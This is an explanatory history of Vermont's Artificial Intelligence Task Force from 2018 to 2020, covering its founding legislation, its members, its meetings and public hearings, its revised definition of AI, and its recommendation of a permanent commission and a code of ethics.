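# The Vermont Artificial Intelligence Task Force, 2018–2020: Members, Meetings and Working Process

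## How the legislature set up the Task Force and who sat on it

The Vermont Artificial Intelligence Task Force was a temporary public body that studied artificial intelligence (AI) for the Vermont legislature between 2018 and 2020. The legislature created it through Act 137 (House bill H.378), which the governor signed on 21 May 2018. Its 14 members met 15 times, held five public hearings and delivered a final report dated 15 January 2020. According to the Vermont Agency of Commerce and Community Development's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force* page, they were charged with investigating the field and making recommendations on the responsible growth of Vermont's emerging technology markets, the use of AI in state government, and state regulation of AI.

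Legislatures set up study bodies like this one for advice on subjects that few of their members know well. Such a body can hear witnesses, hold public meetings and draft proposals, including bills, but it cannot pass laws, regulate companies or give orders to state agencies. Its authority ends on a fixed date, after which nobody is responsible for pressing for its recommendations.

Act 137 originally allowed the Task Force ten meetings and gave it until 30 June 2019. The members first met in September 2018, so they could meet about once a month. A later law, Act 61, raised the limit to 15 meetings and moved the deadline to January 2020.

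### From a permanent commission to a one-year study

Rep. Brian Cina, a Progressive from Burlington, first proposed a state body on AI in the 2017 session. His bill, as introduced, would have created a permanent nine-member commission. It defined AI in terms of simulated consciousness and would have required the commission to propose a test for it.

The definition was a poor fit for the technology that worried people. Cina told VTDigger, a Vermont news site, that AI could be used for surveillance, mass data collection and even violence. A program can do all of those things without simulating consciousness, and software that steers a car or sorts a social media feed doesn't need to simulate it either. Philosophers and scientists also have no agreed test for consciousness, so a commission that took the assignment seriously could have spent its first years on that problem and had little to tell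 a state agency about whether to buy software. The charge the Task Force eventually received includes no test for consciousness.

One witness, Bruce Duncan, worked on something close to what the original bill described. Duncan was managing director of the Terasem Movement Foundation, a non-profit research organization in Lincoln, Vermont, and testified to the House Committee on Energy and Technology on 14 February 2018. The foundation had built Bina48, an animatronic robot meant to simulate a particular person's mind from that person's memories, attitudes, beliefs and mannerisms. Rep. Robin Chesnut-Tangerman, a committee member, told VTDigger he was stunned that such work was going on in Vermont. In written testimony, Duncan urged the legislators to make an AI commission a high priority.

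Instead of the commission, the House committee chose a smaller effort, a six-member task force that would study the subject for a year. Cina and Chesnut-Tangerman both gave lack of knowledge as the reason. Cina said the commission had grown out of the idea of making Vermont a place where people would want to come to develop AI, "but I think we need to learn more before we go down that road." Chesnut-Tangerman said the state was playing catch-up and did not yet know whether it needed to regulate at all.

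That is a sensible reason to start with a study. A legislature that does not know what it wants to regulate has little basis for designing a permanent regulator or adviser, and a one-year body is easier to abandon if it proves useless. But a standing commission could have followed the technology as it changed and answered questions from later legislatures, while the task force could only describe AI as it stood when it reported. In the end, the task force's members asked for a permanent commission.

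Under the six-member version, the chair would have been an expert in ethics appointed by the Chief Justice of the Vermont Supreme Court. The person setting the agenda would therefore have owed the position to neither the governor nor an industry. The work would also have been closely tied to one person's priorities, with the other five members covering computing, law, labor, transport and business.

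### Growth in the Senate

The bill still called for a six-member task force when VTDigger reported on the House's preliminary vote in March 2018. The law enacted two months later gave the task force 14 seats and let the members choose their own chair. The Senate therefore seems to have enlarged it. LegiScan's bill-tracking entry, *VT H0378* (2018), records that the House accepted the Senate's amendment on 1 May, so the two chambers needed no conference committee.

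The witness list gives some idea of who had the senators' attention. On the bill's official page, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the creation of the Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2018), the Senate Committee on Government Operations appears with four sessions on H.378. At the fullest of them, on 5 April, the committee heard from:

- John Quinn, secretary of the Agency of Digital Services, which runs the state's computing
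- Michael Schirling, secretary of the Agency of Commerce
- Darlene Furey, executive director of the Vermont chapter of the National Association of Social Workers
- Dan Smith, a consultant to the legislature's Joint Fiscal Office
- Cina, as the bill's sponsor

Quinn returned for both remaining sessions. The enacted law gave the Agency of Digital Services, the Agency of Commerce and the social workers' association one seat each to fill. This overlap between witnesses and seats is unlikely to be chance, but the official page lists witnesses without summarizing what they asked for, so there isn't enough evidence to say that each won its seat by testifying.

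With 14 seats, the Task Force had a wider range of experience than six members could have offered, but it was also harder to run. A simple majority was eight people rather than four, and most members had other jobs. Members were also likely to take longer to agree on anything contentious, and the law allowed only ten meetings.

Because the members picked their own chair, they could choose someone they trusted and did not have to wait for the Chief Justice to find a candidate. But the law no longer guaranteed that the chair would know anything about ethics, or would come from outside the state agencies whose use of AI was one of the subjects the Task Force was studying.

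### The members

The table lists 11 of the 14 members. Seven Days, a Burlington weekly, reported in an October 2019 profile of one member that the group also included labor leaders.

| Member | Occupation or role | Seat |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Combs | Chief technology officer, Agency of Digital Services | State agency |
| Jessica Vintinner, after Michael Schirling | Agency of Commerce (Schirling was its secretary) | State agency |
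| Joe Segale | Director of policy, planning and research, Agency of Transportation | State agency |
| Christopher Herrick | Deputy commissioner, Department of Public Safety | State agency |
| Brian Cina | State representative and sponsor of H.378 | National Association of Social Workers, Vermont chapter |
| John Cohn | IBM Fellow, MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab | Professional society |
| Donna Rizzo | Professor, University of Vermont | Outside appointee |
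| Eugene Santos | Professor, Dartmouth College | Outside appointee |
| John Dooley | Retired justice, Vermont Supreme Court | Outside appointee |
| Milo Cress | Student | Outside appointee |
| Brian Breslend | Co-chair, later the only chair named | Outside appointee |

The Task Force's draft and final reports list opposite appointing bodies for the two professors, Rizzo and Santos. This section follows the final report because the members approved that text. The difference looks like a clerical error in the draft that was later corrected, and it does not affect who served.

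The Agency of Commerce seat passed from Schirling to Vintinner. Because the law attached the seat to an office, the agency could send someone in the office-holder's place and keep its vote without a new appointment. With the change, the Task Force lost a member who ran the agency and could speak for it on the spot, and who had testified on the bill in the Senate and knew how legislators had arrived at the law.

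### Who had a voice

State agencies held four of the 14 seats, well short of control but half of the eight votes needed for a majority. There were strong reasons to include them, since they would have to carry out any recommendation about AI in government and some already had AI work under way. *Vermont AI Governance & 2025 Council Report Overview* (Combs and Raiche, 2025), a presentation to a House committee, reports that the Agency of Transportation was working on AI in 2018, the year of Act 137. But including the agencies also created a difficulty, because their members were advising on how far the state should restrain its own agencies.

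The Agency of Commerce had the largest role of the four because it called the first meeting and supplied the staff, as well as filling a seat. The Task Force had no employees of its own, so it depended heavily on the agency's staff to book rooms, keep minutes and circulate drafts. The agency was also responsible for economic development, one of the interests that the Task Force had to weigh against the risks of AI. Legislative staff would have been the obvious alternative, and would have kept the administrative work outside the executive branch.

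Segale, a transportation official, joined the Task Force with a definite policy aim. In testimony to the House committee on 21 February 2018, Segale had recommended that the legislature write a law in 2019 to let companies test and deploy automated vehicles on Vermont's roads under state regulation. The pace of change was very uncertain, and Segale gave the committee two widely different forecasts. The conservative forecast was that self-driving vehicles would make up 10 percent of cars on the road by the 2030s, while the ambitious one was that shared automated vehicles would carry 95 percent of passenger miles by 2030.

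The law reserved no seat for an AI company or a business association, although VTDigger reported that one purpose of the six-member version had been to find out which Vermont companies were working on AI. No company or trade group appears on the Vermont General Assembly's witness list either; the closest to a developer was Duncan's foundation, a non-profit. It is unclear whether companies stayed away or were not invited. The legislators had heard from officials, academics, a student and a social workers' association, and they created seats for much the same groups.

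Industry experience came in indirectly, through the professional societies, most clearly in Cohn's case. Seven Days described him as a hardware engineer with four decades at IBM and more than 100 patents, who worked at the laboratory that IBM runs with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He knew how a large company builds AI, but he did not speak for the small Vermont firms that might have to comply with a new rule. Cohn called himself a technology optimist and found the level of public concern about AI surprising, whereas Cina had started from the risks.

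The law reserved no seat for a legislator, but Cina joined as the social workers' appointee. This gave the group a member who could explain what the House had intended and introduce the Task Force's proposals as bills. It also meant that the person who had first asked for a permanent body on AI would help decide whether to recommend one. A reserved seat would have made the Task Force's connection to the legislature explicit, and might have brought in a legislator from a different party or from the Senate.

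Cina, Cress, Combs, Segale and Schirling all took part in the hearings on H.378 before sitting on the Task Force it created. Cress and Combs testified to the House committee on 14 February 2018, a week before Segale. Cress was then a student at Champlain Valley Union High School. *Can we legislate against our artificial intelligence fears* (2018), a Vermont Public radio programme about H.378, credited Cress with an important role in the bill's passage through the House.

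The overlap between witnesses and members was not improper. In a small state, the people willing to testify about AI in 2018 were probably much the same people who would volunteer for a year of meetings. The overlap also saved time, because those members knew the background from the start. But people who testify on a bill to study AI tend to think already that AI matters, and the seating rules did little to bring in a member who thought the study unnecessary. Combs stayed with the subject longest, and by May 2025 was co-chair of the Vermont AI Council, a state body created by a 2022 law.

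### The chair

Act 137 called for the members to choose one chair from among themselves. They chose two co-chairs instead, Breslend and Herrick, one an outside appointee and the other a state official. Under the House's plan, the only chair would have been an ethics expert chosen by the Chief Justice.

The final report names Breslend as the only chair. Either Herrick gave up the post or the Task Force stopped using the title of co-chair, but the Vermont Agency of Commerce and Community Development's page on the Task Force gives no date or reason for the change. Naming a single chair matched the wording of the law, which may be the only reason for the change. If Herrick stepped back, the change would matter more, because the state agencies would have lost their share in running the meetings before the members approved their recommendations.

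## The meetings, the expert witnesses and the 2019 interim report

The Task Force first met on 4 September 2018, about three and a half months after the governor signed Act 137. It met again on 12 October, 29 November and 14 December, and, in 2019, on 18 January and 22 February. Members spent these first six months mainly learning about AI from one another and from outside witnesses.

Other sources give different dates for two of these meetings. The update report puts the November meeting in 2019, which must be a misprint, because the members wrote the report in February of that year. The January date is less certain. CCTV's *A.I. Task Force* (2019), a community television listing, gives the recording date as 15 January, but Front Porch Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force*, a notice in a local events calendar, lists the meeting for 18 January, from noon to four, at National Life in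 Montpelier. An advance notice can't prove that the meeting went ahead as planned, but the 18th is more likely, because a wrong date in the notice would have sent people on the wrong day, while an error in the recording's listing would have inconvenienced nobody.

The January session, held on a weekday afternoon, dealt with medicine, health care and insurance. ORCA Media, a community broadcaster, recorded nearly three and a half hours of it, and the recording aired four times in the first week of February.

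No agenda, minutes or recording has come to light for eight of the Task Force's 15 meetings, all eight held after February 2019. The last meeting with a known date was on 10 January 2020, when the members approved the final report. StateScoop's *Vermont calls for AI ‘code of ethics’* describes the meetings as monthly, which roughly fits the total. The Vermont Agency of Commerce and Community Development links to the final report on its Task Force page, but not to any minutes. ORCA Media may have recorded some of the eight meetings.

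This gap matters because the members did most of their deciding in those months. They had no recommendations in February, but VTDigger (2019) reported that by November they had drafted tentative ones and that Breslend expected the group to ask for a permanent commission and a code of ethics. The surviving documents do not record the meetings at which this change happened. VTDigger still called Breslend a co-chair in November, so if Herrick stepped down as the other co-chair, it was probably in the Task Force's last two months.

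### Case studies and sector witnesses

The task force began with case studies by three of its members on privacy, medical devices and autonomous vehicles. These subjects suited a group with mixed backgrounds, because a person who knows nothing about machine learning can still have a view on who should pay when a self-driving car hits somebody. They also raised the question of how much a state can do. The federal government already regulates the safety of medical devices and the design of cars, while states license drivers and doctors and regulate most insurance. Vermont had more room to act on privacy.

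The Task Force then set up four subcommittees, each covering a part of the economy, to find witnesses. Cohn, the IBM engineer, told Seven Days, "We segmented what we thought AI could be used for in Vermont." His examples were agriculture, natural resources, industry and manufacturing, and services. He said the aim was to think about how AI would affect Vermont rather than about the technology itself.

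The subcommittees generally asked their witnesses the same four questions. Shared questions make it possible to compare a farmer's answers with a hospital's, and they stop each witness from simply giving a standard talk. But they have to be broad enough for everybody, so they are unlikely to bring out the details of one product, such as what data it keeps or how often it makes mistakes, unless members follow up.

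VTDigger's own survey of AI in Vermont, published in the autumn of 2019, gives a good idea of how much the sectors differed:

- On a dairy farm in Bridport, four robots milked more than 200 cows. They also collected data to predict the best times for milking and breeding, and warned the farmer when a cow seemed ill.
- Faraday, a Burlington marketing company, worked out which people were most likely to move to Vermont, using public records and data bought from other firms. A state program then showed those people advertisements on Facebook and LinkedIn.
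- Safwan Wshah, a computer scientist at the University of Vermont, was building a tool with the Agency of Transportation to find and map road signs in photographs taken from a van.
- In South Burlington, an app from a company called Consensus AI asked residents about matters such as snow plowing and cycling to work, then analyzed the answers for city officials.

A single rule for all four would be hard to write. If the milking robot makes a mistake, the farmer who bought it bears most of the loss and has a strong reason to fix it. The people in Faraday's profiles didn't buy anything and may not know that the profiles exist. The state was a Faraday customer and a partner in developing the road-sign tool, so it could have set conditions on both without regulating private companies.

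Dividing the work by sector was a sensible way to find differences like these. It was less suited to problems that occur in every sector, such as biased data, or to uses of AI that belong to no industry. Policing is the clearest example of such a use. One witness told the Task Force about laws that give communities control over police surveillance. Under these laws, police typically need approval from elected officials, after a public hearing, before they buy or use surveillance technology.

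It is not clear who this witness was. The speaker may have come from the American Civil Liberties Union, which has campaigned for these laws across the United States and whose Vermont executive director, James Duff Lyall, sat on the Task Force. But academics and local officials have also worked on such laws.

The testimony concerned a risk that Vermont had mostly not yet faced. Burlington's police chief, Brandon del Pozo, told VTDigger that his department was not rushing into AI and that the city would first need ethical guidelines and a public debate. A later chief could drop that policy, whereas a surveillance law would have made the debate compulsory. Such a law would also have been easier to pass before any department had bought equipment it wanted to keep. Schools were further along than the police, and Lyall named social media monitoring in public schools as a questionable use of AI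 already under way in the state.

### Who had a reason to testify

The members relied on people who were willing to talk to them. This was a good way to learn what AI could do, because a professor or a satisfied user has no reason to hide it, but a poor way to find misuse. Cina admitted to VTDigger that the group did not necessarily know about every use of AI in Vermont, particularly the problematic ones, and that companies gain nothing by approaching the Task Force to encourage rules they would then have to follow. "Unethical people don't report themselves to the government," he said. Cina said the Task Force planned to address the problem, but he did not say how.

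The members could also have asked each state agency for a list of the automated systems it used or planned to buy, which would have covered the uses of AI over which the state had the most power. They could have sought out people affected by AI, such as rejected job applicants or the parents of monitored students, who have more reason than companies to report problems. The surest way to get information from private companies would have been a legal duty to disclose it. Duncan, who had testified for H.378 in 2018, was arguing for such a duty by late 2019. He wanted companies that use AI to be open about their data and its biases, and to be legally liable for injustices that their technology causes.

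The weakness of voluntary testimony affects how much weight to give the members' later caution. Cina said in autumn 2019 that he had no current concerns about specific uses of AI in Vermont and saw no need for specific regulations yet. Lyall agreed with this caution and thought it was too soon to identify risks beyond the few questionable uses already known. They may well have been right, but a group that hears mainly from volunteers would probably have reached the same view even if some companies had been doing serious harm.

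### Stephanie Seguino on jobs, wages and inequality

On 22 February 2019 the members heard from Stephanie Seguino, an economist at the University of Vermont, about what AI might do to jobs, wages and inequality. Her subject was relevant to every sector, since employers in any of them might replace workers with machines.

The best-known number in that debate was an estimate by University of Oxford researchers that 47 percent of jobs were at risk from automation. They judged how easily machines could take over whole occupations, then counted everyone who worked in the vulnerable ones. The main objection is that employers automate tasks rather than whole occupations. One bookkeeper may spend most of the week entering figures, which software can do, and the rest explaining the accounts to a client, which is much harder to automate. Another bookkeeper may do hardly any data entry. The occupational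 method puts both in the same category, while a task-based method counts a job as at risk only if machines could do most of what that particular worker does.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, notes that a small change in method moved the estimated share of jobs at risk from 47 percent to 9 percent. At 47 percent, the state may need to rethink how it supports people who can't find work, while at 9 percent, retraining and ordinary unemployment insurance might be enough.

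Both figures estimate what machines could do, not how many people will be unemployed. An employer may decide that a machine costs too much, or may give workers new tasks to replace the old ones. AEI criticizes a more recent model of job losses for its limited treatment of these possibilities. The task-based figure better indicates how many whole jobs might disappear, but it can understate the disruption, because a worker who loses a third of their tasks may also lose hours or bargaining power.

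Seguino also discussed how the gains from higher productivity can be shared, which affects inequality. When a machine lets a business produce the same amount with less labor, the owner can keep the savings as profit or use them to pay the remaining workers more, shorten their hours without cutting their pay, or lower prices for customers. Which of these happens depends on how much competition the business faces, how easily its workers could find other jobs, whether they have a union, and what the law requires, rather than on the technology itself.

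Bob Sunderland, whose Bridport dairy farm VTDigger visited later that year, paid about $800,000 for four milking robots in 2017. Milk production rose by about 15 percent, he spent less on milking staff, and he no longer had to get up at four in the morning. So most of the gain went to the owner, who had also taken the financial risk. The loss to workers was real but perhaps small, since Sunderland described the milking jobs as undesirable and sometimes hard to fill. Not every farmer can afford such machines, so automation may also widen the gap between farms.

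In the wider debate, Bill Gates and Jeremy Corbyn, among others, have supported a tax on robots, according to AEI. Such a tax would give the public a share of the gains and slow the replacement of workers, but it would apply equally to a farmer who can't find anyone to milk the cows and a company laying off people who want to stay. A tax on profits would avoid that problem but wouldn't specifically protect jobs. A small state also has to consider that businesses may buy their robots elsewhere. The members returned to jobs and inequality when they wrote their recommendations.

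### The update report and the extension

The members owed two legislative committees an update by 15 February 2019, a week before Seguino spoke. By then they had held five meetings, half of the ten that Act 137 allowed. The update contained no recommendations. The members explained in it that they were still learning about the subject, and they asked to hold 15 meetings, submit a second interim report in June and extend the final deadline to September.

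The legislature gave them more than they had asked for. AGORA's *Vermont 2019 Act No.16, Section 20* (2019), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the amended text. (The entry takes its number from the bill, H.16; the law is Act 61.)

| | Act 137, 2018 | Members' request, February 2019 | Act 61, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 10 | 15 | 15, not counting public hearings |
| Second interim report | None | June 2019 | None |
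| Final report | 30 June 2019 | September 2019 | 15 January 2020 |

Without the exemption for hearings, each public hearing would have used up one of the members' working meetings, and they would have had a reason to hold as few hearings as possible.

Act 61 did not require a second interim report, and there is no sign that the members filed one. Dropping it saved them some drafting, but for a June report they would have had to put early ideas on paper with half a year left for criticism. The report would also have covered part of the period for which records are now missing.

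The January deadline probably suited the legislature better than September, because Vermont's annual legislative session begins in January. But the law ended the Task Force on 15 January, the day the report was due. Legislators could invite former members to testify about the report during the session, but could not send the proposals back to the group for more work.

The Vermont Legislature's *H.16 (Act 61)* (2019), the bill's official page, dates the governor's approval of the extension to 17 June 2019, 13 days before the original deadline. For most of the spring, the members therefore could not be sure whether they would have four or nine more meetings after February. A cautious group would have drafted something by May in case the bill failed.

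H.16 was a general bill on boards and commissions, and the Task Force was a small part of it. The committees' listed sessions covered such subjects as the state archives, a pesticide council and the board that runs the 911 service, and none is listed as being about the Task Force. Herrick, its co-chair, appeared before the Senate Committee on Government Operations on 23 April, but the agenda for that session was about 911 and health. The update report went to that committee and to the House Committee on Energy and Technology, which had shaped the original study but is not listed among the committees that worked on H.16. Members of either committee may have discussed the extension informally, but there is little evidence that anyone used it to ask what the Task Force had achieved so far.

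Spending half of the original schedule on education was risky. If the legislature had refused the extension, the task force would have had only four meetings after February to agree on recommendations, hear objections and approve a text. The argument for it is that members who had never worked with AI could hardly debate its regulation in the first month.

The members could have reduced that risk by drafting earlier. Two or three rough proposals in December would have given each later witness something specific to criticize or improve, and the members would have learned just as much. The main ideas were already available. Cina had proposed a permanent commission in 2017, and by November 2019 it was again one of the two recommendations Breslend expected. The other, a code of ethics, was general enough to apply in every sector. The months of testimony may have convinced doubtful members that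 these proposals were right, or led them to drop stricter ones, but neither proposal depended much on what the Task Force had learned about particular industries.

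## The public hearings and the revision of the draft report

The Task Force held five public hearings between May and October 2019. An appendix to the final report lists who attended each one.

| Date (2019) | Place | Venue | Listed attendees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May | Burlington | Generator, a makerspace | 18 |
| 25 June | Lyndonville | A university | 9 |
| 1 October | Norwich | Montshire Museum of Science | 8 |
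| 10 October | Manchester | A town park building | 6 |
| 17 October | Essex Junction | Vermont Tech Jam, a technology and careers fair | 30 |

The attendance lists have 71 entries, but two people appear on two lists each, so the hearings drew 69 different people. Three of the nine at Lyndonville were legislators, who could have reached the task force members without a hearing, and one of the eight at Norwich was a VTDigger reporter.

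The covering letter to the final report dates the hearings from July to December 2019, but the appendix lists two hearings before July and none after 17 October. Public notices from the time confirm four of the five dates in the appendix, so the letter is almost certainly wrong.

The hearings were unevenly spaced. When the task force held its Burlington hearing, its extension was not yet law, and without it the members would have had only a month to use what they heard. After the Lyndonville hearing, they held none for 14 weeks, then three in 17 days. VTDigger reported the task force's tentative recommendations less than four weeks after the last hearing.

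### Invitations and venues

The Task Force tried to make the first hearing sociable. According to Front Porch Forum's *Public Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it offered pizza at Generator, a shared workshop, from 5:30 to 8:30 p.m., to be followed by an informal gathering at a brewery. People could reply through Facebook. Seven Days listed the hearing under "Tech" in its events calendar (*Public Hearing*), which was better suited to reaching people who already followed technology than a parent worried about monitoring in schools.

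Notice of the later hearings was patchier. Vermont Business Magazine's *Public Hearing on Artificial Intelligence in Vermont Oct 1* (2019) covered the Norwich hearing and gave the dates of the two that followed. In *Southern Vermont Public Hearing on Artificial Intelligence in #Vermont*, posted online six days before the Manchester hearing on 10 October, state representative Sibilia (2019) wrote only that more hearings might take place, with details to come. Readers who were busy that day would not have learned from the post about the hearing a week later. Both notices gave an email address for written testimony, which helped people who couldn't travel.

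The Task Force used almost the same invitation in May and October, asking for people's concerns and hopes and for suggestions on "how the task force should direct its work." This was a reasonable request for a group starting its studies. But by October the members had three months left, and it would have been more useful to ask whether Vermont needed a permanent commission or whether a code of ethics should be binding. The notices for the first, third and fourth hearings contained no proposal for people to support or oppose.

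The Tech Jam hearing came closest to doing so. Visitors could share their thoughts and get an update on the Task Force's progress, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Find jobs, make connections, find innovation at 13th Vermont Tech Jam* (2019). The free fair ran from nine to five on a Thursday, with dozens of exhibitors and sessions on internships, blockchain and changing careers. The Task Force's session began at one o'clock.

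That hearing drew 30 people, almost as many as the previous three and half of Burlington's combined, most likely because of the venue. Many people had come to the fair to find work or to recruit, and could attend the hearing without a separate trip. The fair also put the members in a building full of technology companies, which had been missing from the witness list when the legislature considered H.378. But few people outside the industry can take a weekday afternoon off to talk about AI. The Agency of Commerce, which supplied the Task Force's staff, was one of the fair's sponsors. The event promoted the growth of Vermont's technology sector, so people with doubts about that growth had less reason to attend.

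The evening hearings were easier to attend for people with ordinary working hours, although the one in Manchester began at 4:45 p.m., before many people finish work. The members held hearings in Lyndonville in the northeast, Norwich in the east and Manchester in the southwest, which spared some rural residents a long drive to Burlington. Those three hearings drew only 23 of the 71 attendances. The other 48, about two-thirds, were in Burlington and Essex Junction, both in Chittenden County, which has only about a quarter of the state's population.

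Holding a hearing at a museum or a university may also have made it seem like a lecture for people with some background in the subject. The members could have tried libraries, union halls or town meetings, where people gather for other reasons. The Tech Jam hearing showed that going to an existing crowd worked, but the Task Force did this only once, with a crowd that was already interested in technology.

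### What the hearings can show about public opinion

Vermont had about 624,000 residents in 2019, so roughly one in 9,000 came to a hearing. The main problem with treating their views as representative is that they chose to come, and no formula can correct for that without information about everyone who stayed at home. The small number matters less. A yes-or-no question put to 70 randomly chosen residents would have had a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a large majority from a small minority.

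The hearings were better suited to finding problems than to measuring opinion, so the details of what people said matter more than how many said it. A person who described a harm that no member had considered would have helped the Task Force even if nobody else in the room shared the worry.

The published record summarizes the hearings by theme and includes no transcript. It doesn't show how many people raised each subject, what examples they gave, or whether anyone disagreed. The attendance lists don't show who spoke.

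Cohn, who had been surprised by the level of public concern, spoke to Seven Days before the Tech Jam hearing, so his impression came from at most the first four hearings, which had a combined attendance of 41. His impression is good evidence that worry was common at those hearings, but it doesn't show whether most Vermonters or the larger Tech Jam audience felt the same way.

A similar body in New York City held a hearing on the same evening as the Burlington hearing and kept a much fuller record. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force's *Public Engagement Forum* (2019) is a court reporter's transcript of that hearing, which was about how city agencies should use software that makes or supports decisions about people. One of the chairs asked the audience which services the city should deliver with technology, which uses would worry them, what they would want to know about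 a system that might affect them, and whom they would trust to decide whether the city should use it. People can answer these questions without technical knowledge, and their answers would bear directly on policy.

Chancey Fleet, a blind technologist who testified on the invited panel, warned that software might mistake a wheelchair user at an intersection for a bicycle because of the wheels, and that with automated vehicles on the streets, such an error could kill. A summary by theme might reduce this to "disability" or "safety", but an engineer who reads the transcript can test for the specific mistake. Fleet also urged the members to demand a full account of the systems that city agencies were already using, and to keep a detailed record of "answers and silences."

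Vermont's government is much smaller than New York's, and a court reporter costs money. Even New York's transcript has gaps where speakers did not use the microphone. ORCA Media had already recorded one of the Vermont group's regular meetings, so recording each hearing may have been a cheap alternative.

The sparse records also make it hard to tell what the hearings changed. VTDigger reported that the tentative recommendations drew on both feedback and research, but no sentence in the report can be matched to a particular speaker. One late written comment is easier to trace.

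### The definition of AI

The draft report is headed "Final Report 2019", which fits Seven Days' statement in October that the report was due by the end of the year. In the draft, the members used a definition of AI from the Merriam-Webster dictionary, which at the time described AI as a branch of computer science concerned with simulating intelligent behavior in computers, and as a machine's ability to imitate intelligent human behavior.

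This definition is fine for a general reader but not much help to a legislator. It leaves open what counts as intelligent, and imitation is a poor test for software that does things no person would do. For example, it is hard to say which human behavior Faraday's marketing software imitates.

On 7 January 2020, Mike Cole sent the Task Force a written comment calling the definition of AI inadequate and recommending the European Union's. An expert group set up by the European Commission had published that definition in April 2019. It describes AI systems as collecting data about their surroundings, interpreting the data, and deciding what to do to reach a goal that people have given them. Some systems also adjust their behavior based on the effects of their earlier actions.

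In the final report, the members used an adapted version of the European expert group's description of AI systems. The adapted version begins by describing them as "systems (usually software) capable of perceiving an environment" through data. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence* (Slone, 2020) quoted this wording for readers in state government and credited it to the European group, without mentioning that the Vermont members had adapted it.

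The new definition is easier to apply. The milking robots in Bridport clearly qualify, because they find each teat with a laser and act on the data they collect. Faraday's software also qualifies, because it takes in data and selects people for a stated purpose. The definition may be too broad, however, since a thermostat also measures its surroundings and acts to reach a goal, and few people would call it AI. Such breadth would be a serious fault in a law, where the definition decides who has to comply, but the Task Force's report was not binding.

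Cole's comment most likely prompted the change or settled an argument already under way, but the surviving documents can't prove it. The timing fits. Many definitions were available, including one that Congress had put into a defense law in 2018, and the members chose the one Cole had recommended. But they could have arrived at this definition without Cole. They based their code of ethics on guidelines from the same European expert group, so they probably knew its work already, and the two professors or Cohn could easily have objected to a dictionary definition.

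Minutes of the last meeting might settle the question. The final report refers readers to the Vermont Agency of Commerce and Community Development's page for minutes, but the page links to none.

The members did not take up Cole's other requests:

- **Separate definitions** of narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, general AI, which would match people across most intellectual tasks, and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.
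- **A fuller code of ethics** than the short one the members proposed.
- **A reading list** on the subject.

Separate definitions would have been somewhat useful, because a rule suited to software that reads road signs makes little sense for a weapon. But nobody had built general AI in 2020, and military weapons are a federal responsibility. The members would have had to agree on a longer code within three days. A reading list would have been much easier to add and could have helped legislators new to AI. The members may have considered all three proposals and had good reasons to refuse them, but they gave none in the report.

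The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force handled definitions more openly. Its chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, told the May forum that members had spent substantial time on what an automated decision system was and still disagreed in places. While still working, they had posted a guide to the legal terms on their website, so the public could see how they interpreted the law. In Vermont, the definition seems to have changed in the last days, after the final hearing, so nobody who spoke at a hearing could comment on the new one.

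### Other changes and the final vote

The draft also put Vermont "among the first states" to study AI in this way, and the members changed this to "the first state" in the final report. VTDigger had written in November that Vermont was one of only a few states researching the effects of AI. The final report and VTDigger can both be right, since Vermont could have been the first state to create a special task force while others studied AI by different means.

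The stronger claim was good publicity, and Bonette repeated it in *Vermont Releases Report by Nation's First State-Led AI Taskforce*, a news item from Dartmouth's engineering school. StateScoop called the group "first-of-its-kind". Slone more carefully described Vermont as one of the first states to weigh in. The members would have been wiser to keep the draft's wording or say exactly what Vermont had done first, because a reader who finds an earlier state study may start to doubt the rest of the report.

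The members softened the draft's language about mandates for schools. A mandate requires a school to find teachers and class time even if it has none to spare, and the Task Force had no power to provide the money. Softer wording is easier for schools to accept or ignore.

The members added an appendix on what other governments were doing about AI, which let legislators compare the proposals with policies elsewhere. The appendix would have been even more useful at the hearings, where people could have said which policies they wanted Vermont to copy.

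The members approved the final report on Friday, 10 January 2020, three days after Cole's comment and five days before the Task Force ceased to exist. It is not clear whether they had invited comments on the draft or Cole had obtained a copy some other way. They could have used criticism like Cole's more easily in November, when they had two months left for revision.

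## What the members debated and what they recommended

The members made two main recommendations, a permanent commission on AI and a code of ethics. They proposed no new regulations specific to AI, though most of them expected that it would need more regulation. Before settling any of this, they had to decide whether Vermont could influence AI at all.

### Whether a small state can make a difference

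Most of the AI that Vermonters use comes from companies based elsewhere. Few of those companies would redesign a product for such a small market, and some might stop selling in Vermont rather than follow an awkward state rule. Residents would then lose a useful product, and no one else would be safer.

The members still thought Vermont could have an effect, mainly by example. Cina argued in Bonette's news item that good early policies would give Vermont a part in the national and international debate. Cohn told StateScoop that Vermont should lead the other states, and added, "There's no federation of states talking about this." Santos, the Dartmouth professor, expected that every state would eventually have to deal with AI, so a policy that worked in Vermont could save the others some effort.

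This argument depends on other states copying Vermont. According to Bonette, about a dozen states set up similar task forces after Vermont did, but they may have been reacting to the same news about AI. Even if they were copying Vermont, a study is much easier to copy than a regulation.

A better argument, which holds even if no one copies Vermont, is that the state decides what its own agencies buy, what its police may do and how its public schools treat students. It can decide whether a Vermont school district may use a program to monitor children, even though it can't do much about how a company in California designs that program.

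### Regulating now or later

Cohn made a similar distinction between technology and its uses. He told StateScoop that laws about algorithms or how companies do research could limit innovation and business growth in the state. He wanted lawmakers to regulate the areas where people apply AI, such as public safety and autonomous vehicles. "It isn't like there's a line of AI code that makes it somehow regulated," he said.

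This makes sense for image recognition, where the same basic methods can find road signs in photographs or follow a person through a city. A rule about the methods would affect both uses, while a rule about surveillance would affect only the second. The weakness of Cohn's approach is that some harms begin when a company builds the program. An employer who buys hiring software usually can't inspect the data behind it, so a rule for employers may come too late to fix a bias in that data.

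Cina argued for waiting, as did Lyall of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Vermont. Neither saw enough evidence of harm in Vermont to justify specific rules, and Cina told VTDigger, "What I think is needed is further discussion." A legislature that acts before it understands a problem may ban the wrong thing, and small firms would have to pay for compliance in the meantime. Lyall's support for caution is significant because the ACLU often campaigns for limits on surveillance and had no commercial reason to want delay.

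Duncan, who ran the foundation behind the Bina48 robot and was not a member of the Task Force, wanted lawmakers to act at once. He thought the greatest threat to the future of AI was ignorance, especially among public officials. He understood the need to assess AI in Vermont slowly, but thought lawmakers could already impose the disclosure and liability duties he was proposing. "If we just leave this to corporations, we've already seen the downside to that," he told VTDigger.

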